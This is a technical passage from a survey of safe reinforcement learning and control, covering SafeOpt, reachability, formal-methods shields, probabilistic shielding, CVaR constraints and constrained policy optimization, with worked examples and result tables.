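Reachability analysis finds the states from which some controller can keep the system safe under any disturbance within given bounds. In the Simplex example, the cart's motor can brake at 1 meter per second squared. If an unknown push can cancel half of that, a cart moving at 0.8 meters per second may need 0.64 meters to stop. If data show that the push never exceeds 0.1 meters per second squared, the cart needs only 0.36 meters, and the learner can safely drive much closer to the end of the track. However, the safe region now depends on the statistics, and if the error bars are too narrow, it will include states from which the cart cannot stop in time.

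### How SafeOpt enlarges its safe set

Machine learning researchers used the same kind of model for a simpler problem, in which there are no dynamics and the learner only has to choose a good setting. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, wanted to find the setting x with the highest score f(x) without ever trying one whose score is below a threshold h. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, starts with at least one setting that is known to be safe and a constant L, the most that the score can change per unit of distance. The Gaussian process supplies a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) for each setting. Each round has four steps:

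1. Certify a new setting x′ as safe if some safe setting x has l(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h.
2. List the expanders, the safe settings where a result as good as u(x) would certify at least one more setting.
3. List the possible maximizers, the safe settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound.
4. Try the setting with the widest error bar on either list, and update the model.

Suppose a drone's controller has one setting, a whole number from 0 to 10. Each setting has a score, which changes by at most 1 per step. A score below 2 counts as unsafe, and only setting 3 is known to be safe. For simplicity, assume each measurement has an error bar of ±0.5, which grows by 1 in each direction for every step away from a measured setting.

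| Round | Setting tried | Score | Lower bound | Safe settings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2 to 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 2 to 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 2 to 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2 to 8 |

After the first round, the score could be as low as 2.5 one step from setting 3 and 1.5 two steps away, so only settings 2 and 4 become safe. They are equally uncertain, and the algorithm happens to try 4. That trial shows that settings 5 and 6 are safe, and setting 6 now has the widest error bar, from 2.3 to 7.3. The safe set grows again in the third round but not in the fourth. Setting 8 can no longer be the best, because its upper bound of 3.7 is below the lower bound at setting 6. But it is still an expander, because if repeated trials narrowed its error bar to ±0.2, its lower bound would be 3.0 and setting 9 would become safe.

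An ordinary optimizer that always tries the setting with the highest upper bound would have jumped from setting 3 to setting 10, where the upper bound was 11.5. Restricting that rule to safe settings prevents the jump, but in tests on random functions, Sui and colleagues found that the restricted rule sometimes got stuck because it neglected low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set. SafeOpt keeps its list of expanders to avoid this. It still cannot cross a wide unsafe gap, so it cannot reach a better setting on the far side.

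Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no trial ever scores below h and the algorithm eventually finds a setting almost as good as the best one it can safely reach. This probability covers all the trials together. But the proof needs very wide error bars. In round t, they must extend √β standard deviations in each direction, where

β = 2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ).

Here B bounds how irregular the function is, and γ measures how much can be learned about it from t measurements. With B = γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bars in the tenth round would extend about 211 standard deviations on each side, so the algorithm would hardly ever certify anything.

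Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on random functions, recorded film ratings, and recorded muscle responses to electrical stimulation in rats with spinal cord injuries. On the recorded data, SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe choices, while the ordinary optimizer soon made some.

### From settings to a flying drone

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used SafeOpt on a real drone. Angela Schoellig worked at an aerospace institute in Toronto, and Andreas Krause, who had co-written SafeOpt, led a machine learning group at ETH Zurich. The three researchers tuned two numbers that set how strongly the drone's position controller reacts to position error and to velocity. In each trial, the drone had five seconds to move one meter. They set the safety limit close to the starting controller's performance but not exactly at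 it, because an exact match would have left no room to certify nearby settings as safe.

The algorithm could choose among 10,000 combinations, some of which were certain to crash the drone. It began with small changes to the starting values, then searched more widely, and finally concentrated on the best region. None of the 30 trials fell below the limit, and the final controller was fast and smooth. A standard optimizer would have started with the combination whose performance was most uncertain, and that combination makes the drone unstable.

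Berkenkamp and colleagues used error bars of two standard deviations and certified each setting by its own lower bound, without the constant L. These changes made the method practical, but the theorem does not cover error bars that narrow, so the safe flights are only experimental evidence. Their safety also depended on the kernel, which the researchers chose on the assumption that performance changes substantially when a controller value moves by 0.05 to 0.1. If performance had changed much faster than that, the algorithm could have certified a dangerous setting.

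Researchers soon used the same approach to learn the dynamics themselves. Berkenkamp and Krause's group combined Gaussian processes with Lyapunov functions in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). Krause's group then turned to predictive control in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018), which puts error bars around whole predicted trajectories and requires each plan to end in a safe set. That paper appeared at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, and control researchers cited it in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019).

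Control theorists also built safety filters that work with any learner. A barrier-function filter uses a function b(x) that is positive in the safe region, and allows only actions under which b falls at a rate of at most αb, so the system slows down as it nears the edge. A predictive filter, such as the one in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), checks whether a safe plan would still exist after the proposed action. If not, it changes the action as little as possible. A reachability filter lets the learner act freely inside a precomputed safe region and takes over at its boundary.

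### Recht's challenge

In a 2018 survey, Recht examined how well reinforcement learning does on problems that control theorists already understand. In one test, the controller had to move a mass to a target despite a small random disturbance. Recht fitted a linear model to ten observed steps, which was enough to design a nearly optimal controller. Policy gradient, a popular model-free method that adjusts a randomized policy directly from the rewards, needed thousands of times as many steps.

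Part of the reason is that the methods get different amounts of information from each step. If the state has d components, one observed transition gives d equations for fitting a model but only one for fitting a value function. Policy gradient has the further problem that it multiplies each update by the reward. Subtracting a million from every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but by Recht's estimate it makes the basic method about a million times slower. Users normally subtract an average reward to reduce this effect, as Recht did in the test.

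Recht's preferred alternative came from work with Dean and others on linear systems with quadratic costs. It fits a model, estimates how wrong the model could be, and then designs a controller that works for every system within that margin. If J* is the lowest possible cost and Ĵ the cost of the resulting controller, then after T observed steps

(Ĵ − J*) / J* ≲ √((d + p) / T),

where p is the number of inputs, and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the system. Halving the gap takes about four times as much data. Earlier guarantees for adaptive control described only what happens in the limit of endless data, whereas this one says that a finite amount is enough to stabilize the system. It does not cover the experiment that collects the data, in which random inputs drive a system that may be unstable.

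Mania, Guy and Recht then tested random search on a standard reinforcement learning benchmark, a set of simulated walking robots. The method creates two versions of a policy by shifting all its parameters slightly in a random direction and by the same amount in the opposite direction. It runs both versions and moves the parameters towards the better one. The policies were linear, so each action was a weighted sum of the state variables, which the program first rescaled. These policies matched the best published results on all the tasks, including those of deep neural networks.

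Recht concluded that the tasks were much easier than people had believed, and that some policies exploited approximations in the simulator. Because random search was fast, the team could repeat the humanoid task 100 times. Almost a quarter of the runs were slow to learn, and some produced very odd gaits. Researchers who reported only a few runs could easily have missed this.

### The reinforcement learning side's reply

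Random search doesn't use a model either, so its success is a stronger argument against the benchmarks and the need for deep networks than against model-free learning. The work on random search also built on results from reinforcement learning researchers. Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI had already used random search to train neural networks on these tasks, and Rajeswaran and colleagues had shown that linear policies were sufficient.

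Supporters of model-free methods also argue that a good policy for one task can be easier to find than a good model of the whole system. This argument is weak for a linear system, where the model is a small table of numbers. It is much stronger for a walking robot, whose equations change whenever a foot touches the ground, or for a robot that acts on camera images. Recht chose linear problems because they are simple enough to analyze, but they are also the problems where fitting a model works best.

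Planning with a model can be slow. In 2012, a predictive controller for the simulated humanoid took seven times as long to compute a motion as the motion lasted. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still object that predictive control has to solve an optimization problem at every step. A trained policy needs less computation at each step because most of it is done during training.

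Recht did not want either side to win outright. One of his favored examples in the survey was a predictive controller by Rosolia, Carvalho and Borrelli that learns from repeated laps around a track. It records how long it took to finish from each state it has visited, and every new plan must end in one of those states. It can therefore try a faster path as long as it can return to a state from which it has already finished safely. After a few laps, it drove a radio-controlled car better than a human operator.

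### A conference and two surveys

The Conference on Learning for Dynamics and Control (L4DC) first met in 2019, at MIT. Melanie Zeilinger, who had worked on both the reachability method and the predictive filter, edited its 2020 proceedings with Recht, Tomlin and others, and they were published in a machine learning series. Researchers had been sending this work to either control or machine learning conferences, and they now had a venue where reviewers could be expected to know both fields.

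Hewing, Wabersich, Menner and Zeilinger published a survey of learning-based predictive control in 2020. It divides the methods into those that learn the model, those that learn the controller's costs and constraints, and those that use predictive control to keep another learner safe. Wang and Chapman single out the survey's attention to safety. A broader survey by Brunke and colleagues, published in 2022, also covers reinforcement learning that encourages safe behavior without guaranteeing it. Members of the same group released safe-control-gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing methods from control and reinforcement learning.

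Brunke and colleagues' three levels of safety made such comparisons easier. If W is correct, the two-model controller reaches the highest level, where the system never breaks a constraint. SafeOpt's theorem is at the middle, probabilistic level, although its probability covers the whole series of trials instead of one step. A higher level is not always better, because it usually requires more knowledge in advance, and a hard guarantee based on a wrong error bound may be less useful than an accurate probabilistic one.

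### How much of the divide remains

When the surveys appeared, the two sides still differed over how much a method may assume about the dynamics, whether a constraint must hold always or only on average, and whether a proof or a benchmark score is better evidence. Three papers from 2026 suggest that the first two differences no longer separate the two fields.

Vignola and colleagues, including Krause and Zeilinger, present an algorithm that draws many possible versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process and looks for a policy that stays within a cost limit in all of them. The limit applies to expected cost, as is usual in reinforcement learning, but it must hold in every episode of learning, not just at the end. The researchers state that no policy can be certified as safe without prior knowledge, as control theorists had long maintained. Their method needs a prior model with a known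 bound on its error and a starting policy that is safe for every system within that bound.

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, start from a classical idea in control, a set of states that the controller can keep the system inside. Because the dynamics are random and unknown, they require the system to stay inside only with high probability and for a fixed number of steps. They estimate the set from data and use it to filter the actions of any reinforcement learner. The designer still has to supply the right features to describe the dynamics.

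Of the three, *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, by Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), makes the sharpest criticism of average constraints. They work in control and mechanical engineering departments but use policy gradients, a reinforcement learning method. They point out that expected cost does not show whether the current action is leading towards a state from which a violation is unavoidable, and that the learner gets less information as violations become rarer. In the simplest case, their replacement gives a state the value γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation, or zero if there is none. With γ = 0.99, a violation ten steps ahead gives 0.90 but one 500 steps ahead gives only 0.007, so a learner with imperfect estimates could still overlook distant dangers.

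All three papers contain both proofs and experiments, but the proofs don't fully cover the practical versions of the methods.

| Work | What the proof covers | What the practical version does |
|---|---|---|
| Vignola and colleagues | Gaussian process models with enough sampled dynamics | Uses far fewer samples, and neural networks for larger problems |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | A set fixed in advance, with separate data for each stage of the calculation | Reuses the same data to find the set and keep updating it |
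| Hao and colleagues | Deterministic dynamics and exact gradients | Estimates gradients from trial runs |

The gap can be large. For four state variables, an error bound of B = 2 and a failure probability of 0.05, Vignola and colleagues' formula requires about 490,000 sampled versions of the dynamics, if the term for how precisely a sample must match the true dynamics equals 1. They report that far fewer were enough in practice, and their tests include real robots. Hao and colleagues' policy stayed safe from every starting state they tested in an emergency-braking task, and performed about 1 percent worse than the optimum on average. On four harder control tasks, it kept safety violations low but did not eliminate them.

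## Shields computed by formal methods, from 2015

Hashimoto and colleagues' filter keeps a system inside a set of states that it never has to leave. Researchers in formal verification had been computing such sets for decades, mainly for digital circuits and other systems with finitely many states. In 2015 some of them used the calculation to build a component that corrects faulty hardware, which they called a shield. Within two years they were using shields to restrict reinforcement learners.

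### Synthesis and supervisory control

In the early 1960s the logician Alonzo Church asked for a procedure that would turn a logical formula relating inputs to outputs into a circuit that satisfies it. Büchi and Landweber solved the problem in 1969 by treating it as a game between two players. The first player picks the inputs, the second picks the outputs, and the second wins if the formula holds forever. A winning strategy for the second player that needs only finite memory can be built as a circuit. Pnueli and Rosner took up the problem for temporal logic in 1989, and the field became known as reactive synthesis.

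Ramadge and Wonham's supervisory control theory of 1987 addressed a similar problem in control theory. A supervisor can disable some events, such as starting a machine, but not others, such as a breakdown. It should rule out every forbidden sequence of events while disabling as few events as possible. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes a shield as a supervisor of this kind, with the learner as the controller beneath it.

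### A traffic light with bugs

In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) wanted to protect designs that were too complex to verify. Synthesizing the whole design would have required a complete specification, which can be as hard to write as the design itself. A shield requires a specification of only the few most critical properties. It reads the design's inputs and outputs and changes an output only when necessary to enforce those properties.

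In an example from Bloem and colleagues, a controller runs the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green together, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. Both must also be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. Permanent red lights would satisfy these rules, so Bloem and colleagues also required minimum interference. After an error, the shield's output may differ from the controller's for at most k consecutive steps.

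The traffic light controller had two deliberately planted bugs. The first, which appeared only in a rare situation, moved green straight from the farm road to the highway. The shield showed red to both roads for one step, then let the controller's outputs through again. The second bug stopped only the highway when an emergency vehicle approached, so the shield stopped the farm road too. The shield took a fraction of a second to compute and needed five one-bit memories and 41 logic gates.

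After an error, the shield has no way to determine which legal output the controller should have given, so it tracks all the possibilities until later outputs make this clear. This can make the calculation much larger. For a circuit that shares a data connection among several components, small sets of properties took 0.1 seconds, but three of the nine sets exceeded the one-hour limit.

The method assumes that errors are rare. If a second error occurs within the k steps, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer keeps its changes small. An exploring learner makes errors all the time, so the method had to be adapted for reinforcement learning.

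### The safety game

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while satisfying a temporal logic safety specification both during and after learning. García and Fernández's earlier definition allowed safety to be required in only one of those phases.

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as G for "always" and X for "at the next step". Every violation of a safety specification shows up after finitely many steps. "The tank never overflows" is a safety specification, but "the drone eventually arrives" is not, because a drone that has not yet arrived may still do so.

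Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. Between 0 and 1 liter flows out per second. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 liters flow in, and when it is closed, nothing does. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The learner has to save heating energy, which depends on the water level in a way it does not know. The rule for closing the valve is

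G( (open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close) ).

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. A matching rule applies to opening the valve, and two more rules require the level to stay above 0 and below 100.

The shield also needs an abstraction, which is a finite model of everything the environment might do. For the tank, this consists of the limits on the flows. The abstraction omits probabilities and energy use. It must include every event that can happen, though it may also include some that never do.

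The specification and the abstraction together define a safety game between the learner, which sets the valve, and an environment that picks the most harmful flows it can. To solve the game, the program starts with the set W₀ of all states that do not already violate the specification. It then repeatedly computes

Wₖ₊₁ = { s in Wₖ : some action keeps every possible next state in Wₖ }

until the set stops shrinking. The final set W is the winning region, and the shield allows exactly those actions that are sure to keep the system in W. Reachability analysis does a similar calculation for continuous states.

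The tank is simple enough to solve by hand if its level is a whole number from 1 to 99. A state then consists of the level, the valve setting and how many more seconds the valve must keep that setting.

| Pass | Removed with the valve open | Removed with the valve closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 98 or 99, at least 1 second to go | Level 1, at least 1 second to go |
| 2 | Level 96 or 97, 2 seconds to go | Level 2, 2 seconds to go |
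| 3 | None | None |

The first pass removes a level of 98 because the water could reach 100 in the next second and the valve cannot close in time. The second pass removes a level of 96 because the water could reach 98 with one second to go, a state that the first pass removed.

The shield forbids opening the valve at level 94 because the level could reach 96 with two seconds left before the valve can close. Opening it at 93 is allowed because the level can rise at most to 95, 97 and then 99 before the valve can close. Similarly, the valve may close at level 4 but not at 3. From 4, the level can fall to 1, but the valve can then open, and at least as much water flows in as out. Alshiekh and colleagues found the same limits of 4 and 93 by solving a game with 602 states.

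The shield forbids an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation of the specification, whatever the learner did next. A shield that allowed more actions would need a better abstraction to guarantee that the specification holds.

### A list of actions or a correction

Alshiekh and colleagues placed the shield either before or after the learner's choice. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions. The learner then faces an MDP with fewer actions, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges here. The learner must observe the shield's state, because in the tank example the available actions depend on how long ago the valve moved.

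A post-posed shield lets the learner choose an action and replaces it if it is unsafe. This works even with a policy that can't be retrained. The learner can also rank actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. Learning then converges only if the rule for choosing replacements stays fixed.

The designer still has to decide how to reward the learner for an action the shield replaced. The designer can penalize that action or credit it with the reward the replacement earned. Crediting it gives the learner no incentive to avoid unsafe actions, and even a penalty does not guarantee that the learner will avoid them. The shield therefore has to stay on after training, as Phan and colleagues' pendulum experiment later confirmed.

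In a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, the shield took 0.6 seconds to compute, and only the learner that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalties found the best path. In a 9-by-9 grid with bombs, the shield took 2 seconds to compute. An unshielded learner with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the highest reward in that grid.

The third test used a neural network to drive a simulated car around a block. In each step the car moved 3 pixels and could turn at most 7.5 degrees, so its tightest turn had a radius of about 23 pixels. The shield's only input was which walls were less than 60 pixels away, and this was enough to prevent every crash, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game *Seaquest*, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and the score was about the same as without the shield. In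 the tank test, learners with and without a shield all found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

These results suggest that a shield can speed up learning by keeping the learner out of states that end the run. But most of the tests were small, and both grids had an exact abstraction.

### Checking whether reality fits the model

In 2018, Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* modeled continuous motion instead of a finite game. Its model is a hybrid program, which combines a controller's discrete choices with differential equations for the physics. An engineer uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that every permitted choice is safe. Another tool then turns the model into two arithmetic checks. The controller monitor checks whether a proposed action is permitted, and the model monitor checks whether the system has just moved as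 the equations predict.

Their example is a car that follows another. Let p be the gap between the cars, v its rate of change, A the rate at which the follower can make v increase, and B the rate at which it can make v decrease. The follower may spend T seconds closing in only if

p + vT − BT²/2 ≥ (v − BT)²/(2A).

The left side is the gap after T seconds, and the right side is the distance the follower would then need to stop closing in. With A = B = 2 meters per second squared, T = 1 second and a gap shrinking at 6 meters per second, the gap must be at least 23 meters.

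Fulton and Platzer proved that if the model is accurate, every state the learner visits is safe. They then tested Q-learning with and without the monitors from 12,848 starting states. Each policy could crash, fall too far behind the lead car, or follow it steadily.

| Training steps | Monitors | Crash | Fall behind | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Yes | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | No | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
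| 100,000 | Yes | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | No | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The monitors prevented every crash, but even after 100,000 steps the car followed the car ahead steadily from fewer than 4 percent of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that the monitored learner fell behind less often than the unmonitored one, but in their figures it did so more than five times as often. Always increasing the gap is safe under their model, and the learner had not learned to do much better.

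If the model monitor detects a mismatch, the learner may take any action, because the proof no longer justifies forbidding any. In a test where the gap suddenly shrank by two units on 5 percent of steps, the monitored policies crashed from at most 7 starting states and the others from more than 10,500. When the disturbance occurred on half of the steps, rewarding the learner for returning to states that fit the model reduced crashes from 41 to 34. Fulton and Platzer's 2019 follow-up, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, uses several candidate models instead of a single correct one.

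### Shields that allow some risk

An absolute shield never lets the robot onto the ledge, however small the chance of a fall. If the detour also had a one-in-a-billion chance of a fall, no action would count as safe and no such shield would exist. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues therefore computed probabilities of failure. A version of the paper appeared at the concurrency conference CONCUR in 2020.

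For each action a, a model checker calculates m(a), the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps after taking a. If m* is the smallest of these values in the current state, the shield allows a when

δ m(a) ≤ m*,

with δ between 0 and 1. Since the safest action always passes, the learner always has something to do. However, δ = 0.5 allows twice the minimum risk, which may be harmless if the minimum is 0.001 but means certain failure if it is 0.5. On the ledge, where the detour has no risk, any δ above zero forbids the crossing.

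The 2024 review by Koenighofer and colleagues instead uses an absolute threshold and allows an action a when m(a) ≤ ε. If ε is below 0.02, the shield blocks the ledge and the robot takes the detour, for a return of 7. If ε is 0.02 or above, the shield allows both routes and the learner takes the ledge, for an expected return of 8. No threshold gives the 7.5 that the constrained MDP achieved with a coin toss, because the shield checks each action separately. But the robot's risk never exceeds ε on any single crossing.

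But small risks add up over repeated crossings. If the robot crosses every day and ε is 0.02, the shield allows the ledge each day because the robot could take the detour on every later crossing. After 100 crossings by the ledge, the chance of at least one fall is 87 percent. A shield could instead track the risks already taken, but Koenighofer and colleagues consider such methods conservative and hard to compute. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) continues work on guarantees of this kind.

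Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the video game *Pac-Man*, where the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They first estimated the ghosts' behavior from observations in small mazes. The full game has about 10⁵⁰ states, largely because each dot may be present or already collected. Dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, so the researchers left them out of the safety model, reducing it to about 10¹² states. They also looked only ten steps ahead and treated each ghost separately. The results below are from 300 training games.

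| Maze and ghosts | Time to compute shield | Score without / with shield | Games won without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, 1 ghost | 10 minutes | −360 / 535 | 4% / 84% |
| 17 × 6, 2 ghosts | 18 minutes | −196 / 254 | 4% / 40% |
| 17 × 10, 3 ghosts | 61 minutes | −221 / −41 | 1% / 7% |
| 27 × 25, 4 ghosts | 5.5 hours | −129 / 340 | 0% / 0% |

In the largest maze, the shield kept the player alive longer, but its ten-step lookahead was too short to predict that ghosts would surround the player. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a forklift's success rate from 16 to 71 percent.

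In one of Koenighofer and colleagues' demonstrations, a drone delivered packages between buildings, with a 5 percent chance of wind pushing it off course. The drone learned faster and received higher rewards with shields set to risk thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 than with no shield or a shield that allowed no risk. The zero-risk shield made the drone take the long way around a building.

### If the model is wrong

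The main objection to shields is that their guarantee holds only if the abstraction covers how the real system can behave. If the tank's inflow could reach 2.5 liters per second instead of 2, opening the valve at level 93 could bring the water to 100.5 liters. A designer who allowed for 3 liters per second would prevent this, but the valve could then open only at level 90 or below. The finite model also has to include what is relevant to safety. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield cannot ensure that a camera system recognizes an object correctly.

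Alshiekh and colleagues' construction handles mismatches between the environment and the abstraction badly. If the tank does something the abstraction rules out, the game counts this as a win for the learner, and the shield allows every action from then on. The proof is still correct because it covers only environments that fit the abstraction, but an engineer would probably want the valve to close. Fulton and Platzer's method at least detects the mismatch, but it also lets the learner do anything afterward. Wang and colleagues' version of Simplex responds to a similar alarm by switching to another controller.

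Alshiekh and colleagues reply that some model is necessary, because without one nobody could know which actions to forbid. One way to reduce the burden is to learn the model, as Jansen and colleagues did for the ghosts. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also use learned models.

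Rare accidents are again a problem when the model is learned from data. After 50 crossings of the ledge, there is a 36 percent chance that the robot has never fallen, and a model fitted to that record would give a risk of zero. A more cautious shield would use the highest risk that is plausible given the record. At 95 percent confidence, that is 5.8 percent after 50 safe crossings, and it falls below 2 percent only after 149. The shield would allow no crossings until then, so the data have to come from elsewhere, such as recordings of an existing policy. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen study shields for learning from such data in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

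Another group of methods calculates risks while the system runs, for the states it may soon reach. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues developed this approach in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) and *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It avoids computing a complete shield in advance, which took hours for the largest *Pac-Man* maze. It does not correct errors in the model, although new data are easier to include when the program is already recalculating. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), by Feng, Zhu, Platzer and Laurent, continues the theorem-proving approach.

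### Shields and the older filters

A shield checks actions, as the switching logic in Simplex does. Shields, Simplex, and Perkins and Barto's action limits each require the designer to supply something different.

| | Simplex | Lyapunov action limits | Absolute shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer supplies | A trusted controller and its safe region | A Lyapunov function and actions that lower it | A specification and a finite abstraction |
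| Learner's freedom | Any action until the region's edge | Only actions that make progress | Any action that keeps the system in the winning region |
| Guarantee | The system stays in the safe region | The system reaches its target | The system never violates the specification |
| Main difficulty | The region may be small | The function may be hard to find | The model may have too many states |

The safe region in Simplex contains states from which one particular controller can keep the system safe, whereas a shield's winning region contains every state from which some policy can do so under the abstraction. For the cart on its track, a shield on a fine grid could include most of the safe states that the trusted controller's ellipse left out. But the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, while an ellipsoid in ten dimensions can be described by a 10-by-10 matrix.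 Shields can also easily enforce timing rules, such as the three-second rule for the valve.

A safety specification does not require progress, so a drone that hovers until its battery runs out may never violate it. Koenighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep the drone out of states from which it could no longer reach its destination. If the learner also keeps trying random actions, the drone will eventually get there. Perkins and Barto had made the same argument about their pendulum.

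Gordon had already used formal checks on learning agents in 2000. Alshiekh and colleagues do not cite Gordon, Simplex, or Perkins and Barto. They describe the reinforcement learning and formal methods views of safety as "mostly isolated". They compare the shield to a teacher, a category they knew from García and Fernández's survey, which had left out the older filters. Bloem and colleagues' 2015 paper cites Church, Büchi and Landweber, but no work on supervisory control.

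Fulton and Platzer mention Simplex without citing it, and argue that their method also carries over the proof about the controller. They call it the first approach to provably safe reinforcement learning, although Perkins and Barto had published safety theorems for learners sixteen years earlier. Jansen and colleagues cite the newer Lyapunov work by Berkenkamp and by Chow, but not Perkins and Barto. A 2024 review by Koenighofer and colleagues covers more of the related work. It cites Ramadge and Wonham and three papers on Simplex, and says that Fulton and Platzer developed similar ideas independently, but it also omits Perkins and Barto.

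## Constrained policy optimization with neural networks, from 2015

A shield requires a specification and a finite model of the environment. Researchers who trained neural networks to control simulated robots usually had neither, since the state of a four-legged robot includes dozens of continuous variables. They could more easily count the unsafe steps in each run and limit the expected number, which makes the problem a constrained MDP. But they needed new algorithms, because the classical linear program was far too large for such robots and Borkar's 2005 algorithm stored an entry for every state.

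### Limiting the worst runs

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, limited the tail of the cost instead of its average. They used conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. If Z is the total cost of a run and α a confidence level, then

CVaR(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) }.

This is the average cost of the worst 1 − α fraction of runs, although the paper's text gives the fraction as α. The minimum occurs when ν is the value-at-risk, the smallest value such that at least a fraction α of runs have that cost or less.

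Suppose a robot's runs have a cost of 0 with probability 0.90, 10 with probability 0.08 and 100 with probability 0.02. The average cost is 2.8. At α = 0.95, the worst 5 percent of runs are the 2 percent with a cost of 100 and another 3 percent with a cost of 10, so their average is (0.02 × 100 + 0.03 × 10) / 0.05 = 46. The formula gives the same answer at ν = 10, since 10 + 0.02 × 90 / 0.05 = 46.

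CVaR also distinguishes between policies with the same expected cost. At α = 0.95, a policy that incurs a cost of 1 in every run has a CVaR of 1, while one that incurs a cost of 100 in one run out of a hundred has a CVaR of 20.

Chow and colleagues put a Lagrange multiplier λ on the CVaR and updated the threshold ν fastest, the policy more slowly, and λ slowest, as in Borkar's algorithm. The best action can depend on how much cost the run has already incurred, so their actor-critic versions add a running budget to the state. This budget starts at ν, and after each step the program subtracts the new cost and divides by γ. They proved that the method converges to a locally optimal policy. It needs a lot of data, because at α = 0.95 only about one run in twenty gives information about the tail.

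In one test, a buyer had 20 periods in which to accept a price that kept doubling or halving. Limiting the CVaR to 3 reduced the CVaR of the actor-critic method from 3.33 to 2.21 and raised its average cost from 1.11 to 1.34. A policy-gradient version was too cautious, with a CVaR of 2.00 and an average cost 70 percent higher than without the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute such excess caution to local optima.

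They also tried limiting the probability of a cost of 3 or more to 5 percent. This lowered the 95th percentile of the actor-critic method's cost from 3.22 to 2.30. Such a limit does not restrict how far costs can exceed 3, however, and the average of the worst 5 percent rose from 3.33 to 4.01.

### Small steps inside a trust region

The policies in those tests used fixed features rather than neural networks. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) set out to train networks with thousands of parameters while keeping every policy during training close to the cost limit. Their algorithm, CPO, returns to a limit on expected cost and extends trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a 2015 method that improves a network in small steps because one bad update can ruin it.

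The advantage A(s, a) of an action is how much more return it brings than the current policy's average in that state. A_C(s, a) is the same quantity for costs. If π is the current policy and π′ a new one, their expected costs differ by exactly

C(π′) − C(π) = E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where the average is over the states and actions of π′. The learner has no data on which states π′ would visit, so CPO uses those that π visited. This is a good approximation as long as the two policies are similar. Each update from policy π_k therefore solves

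maximize E[A(s, a)] subject to C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and KL(π‖π_k) ≤ δ,

with states from π_k and actions from the new policy π. The last condition defines the trust region. It keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, averaged over states, below δ.

For a neural network this is still too hard to solve directly, so CPO simplifies it. Let x be the change in the network's parameters, g the gradient of the objective, b the gradient of the cost, and z = C(π_k) − d the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit. The problem becomes

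maximize gᵀx subject to z + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ,

where the matrix H describes how quickly the divergence grows in each direction. When a solution exists and both constraints bind, it has the form x = H⁻¹(g − λb)/μ, with one multiplier λ for the cost limit and another, μ, for the trust region.

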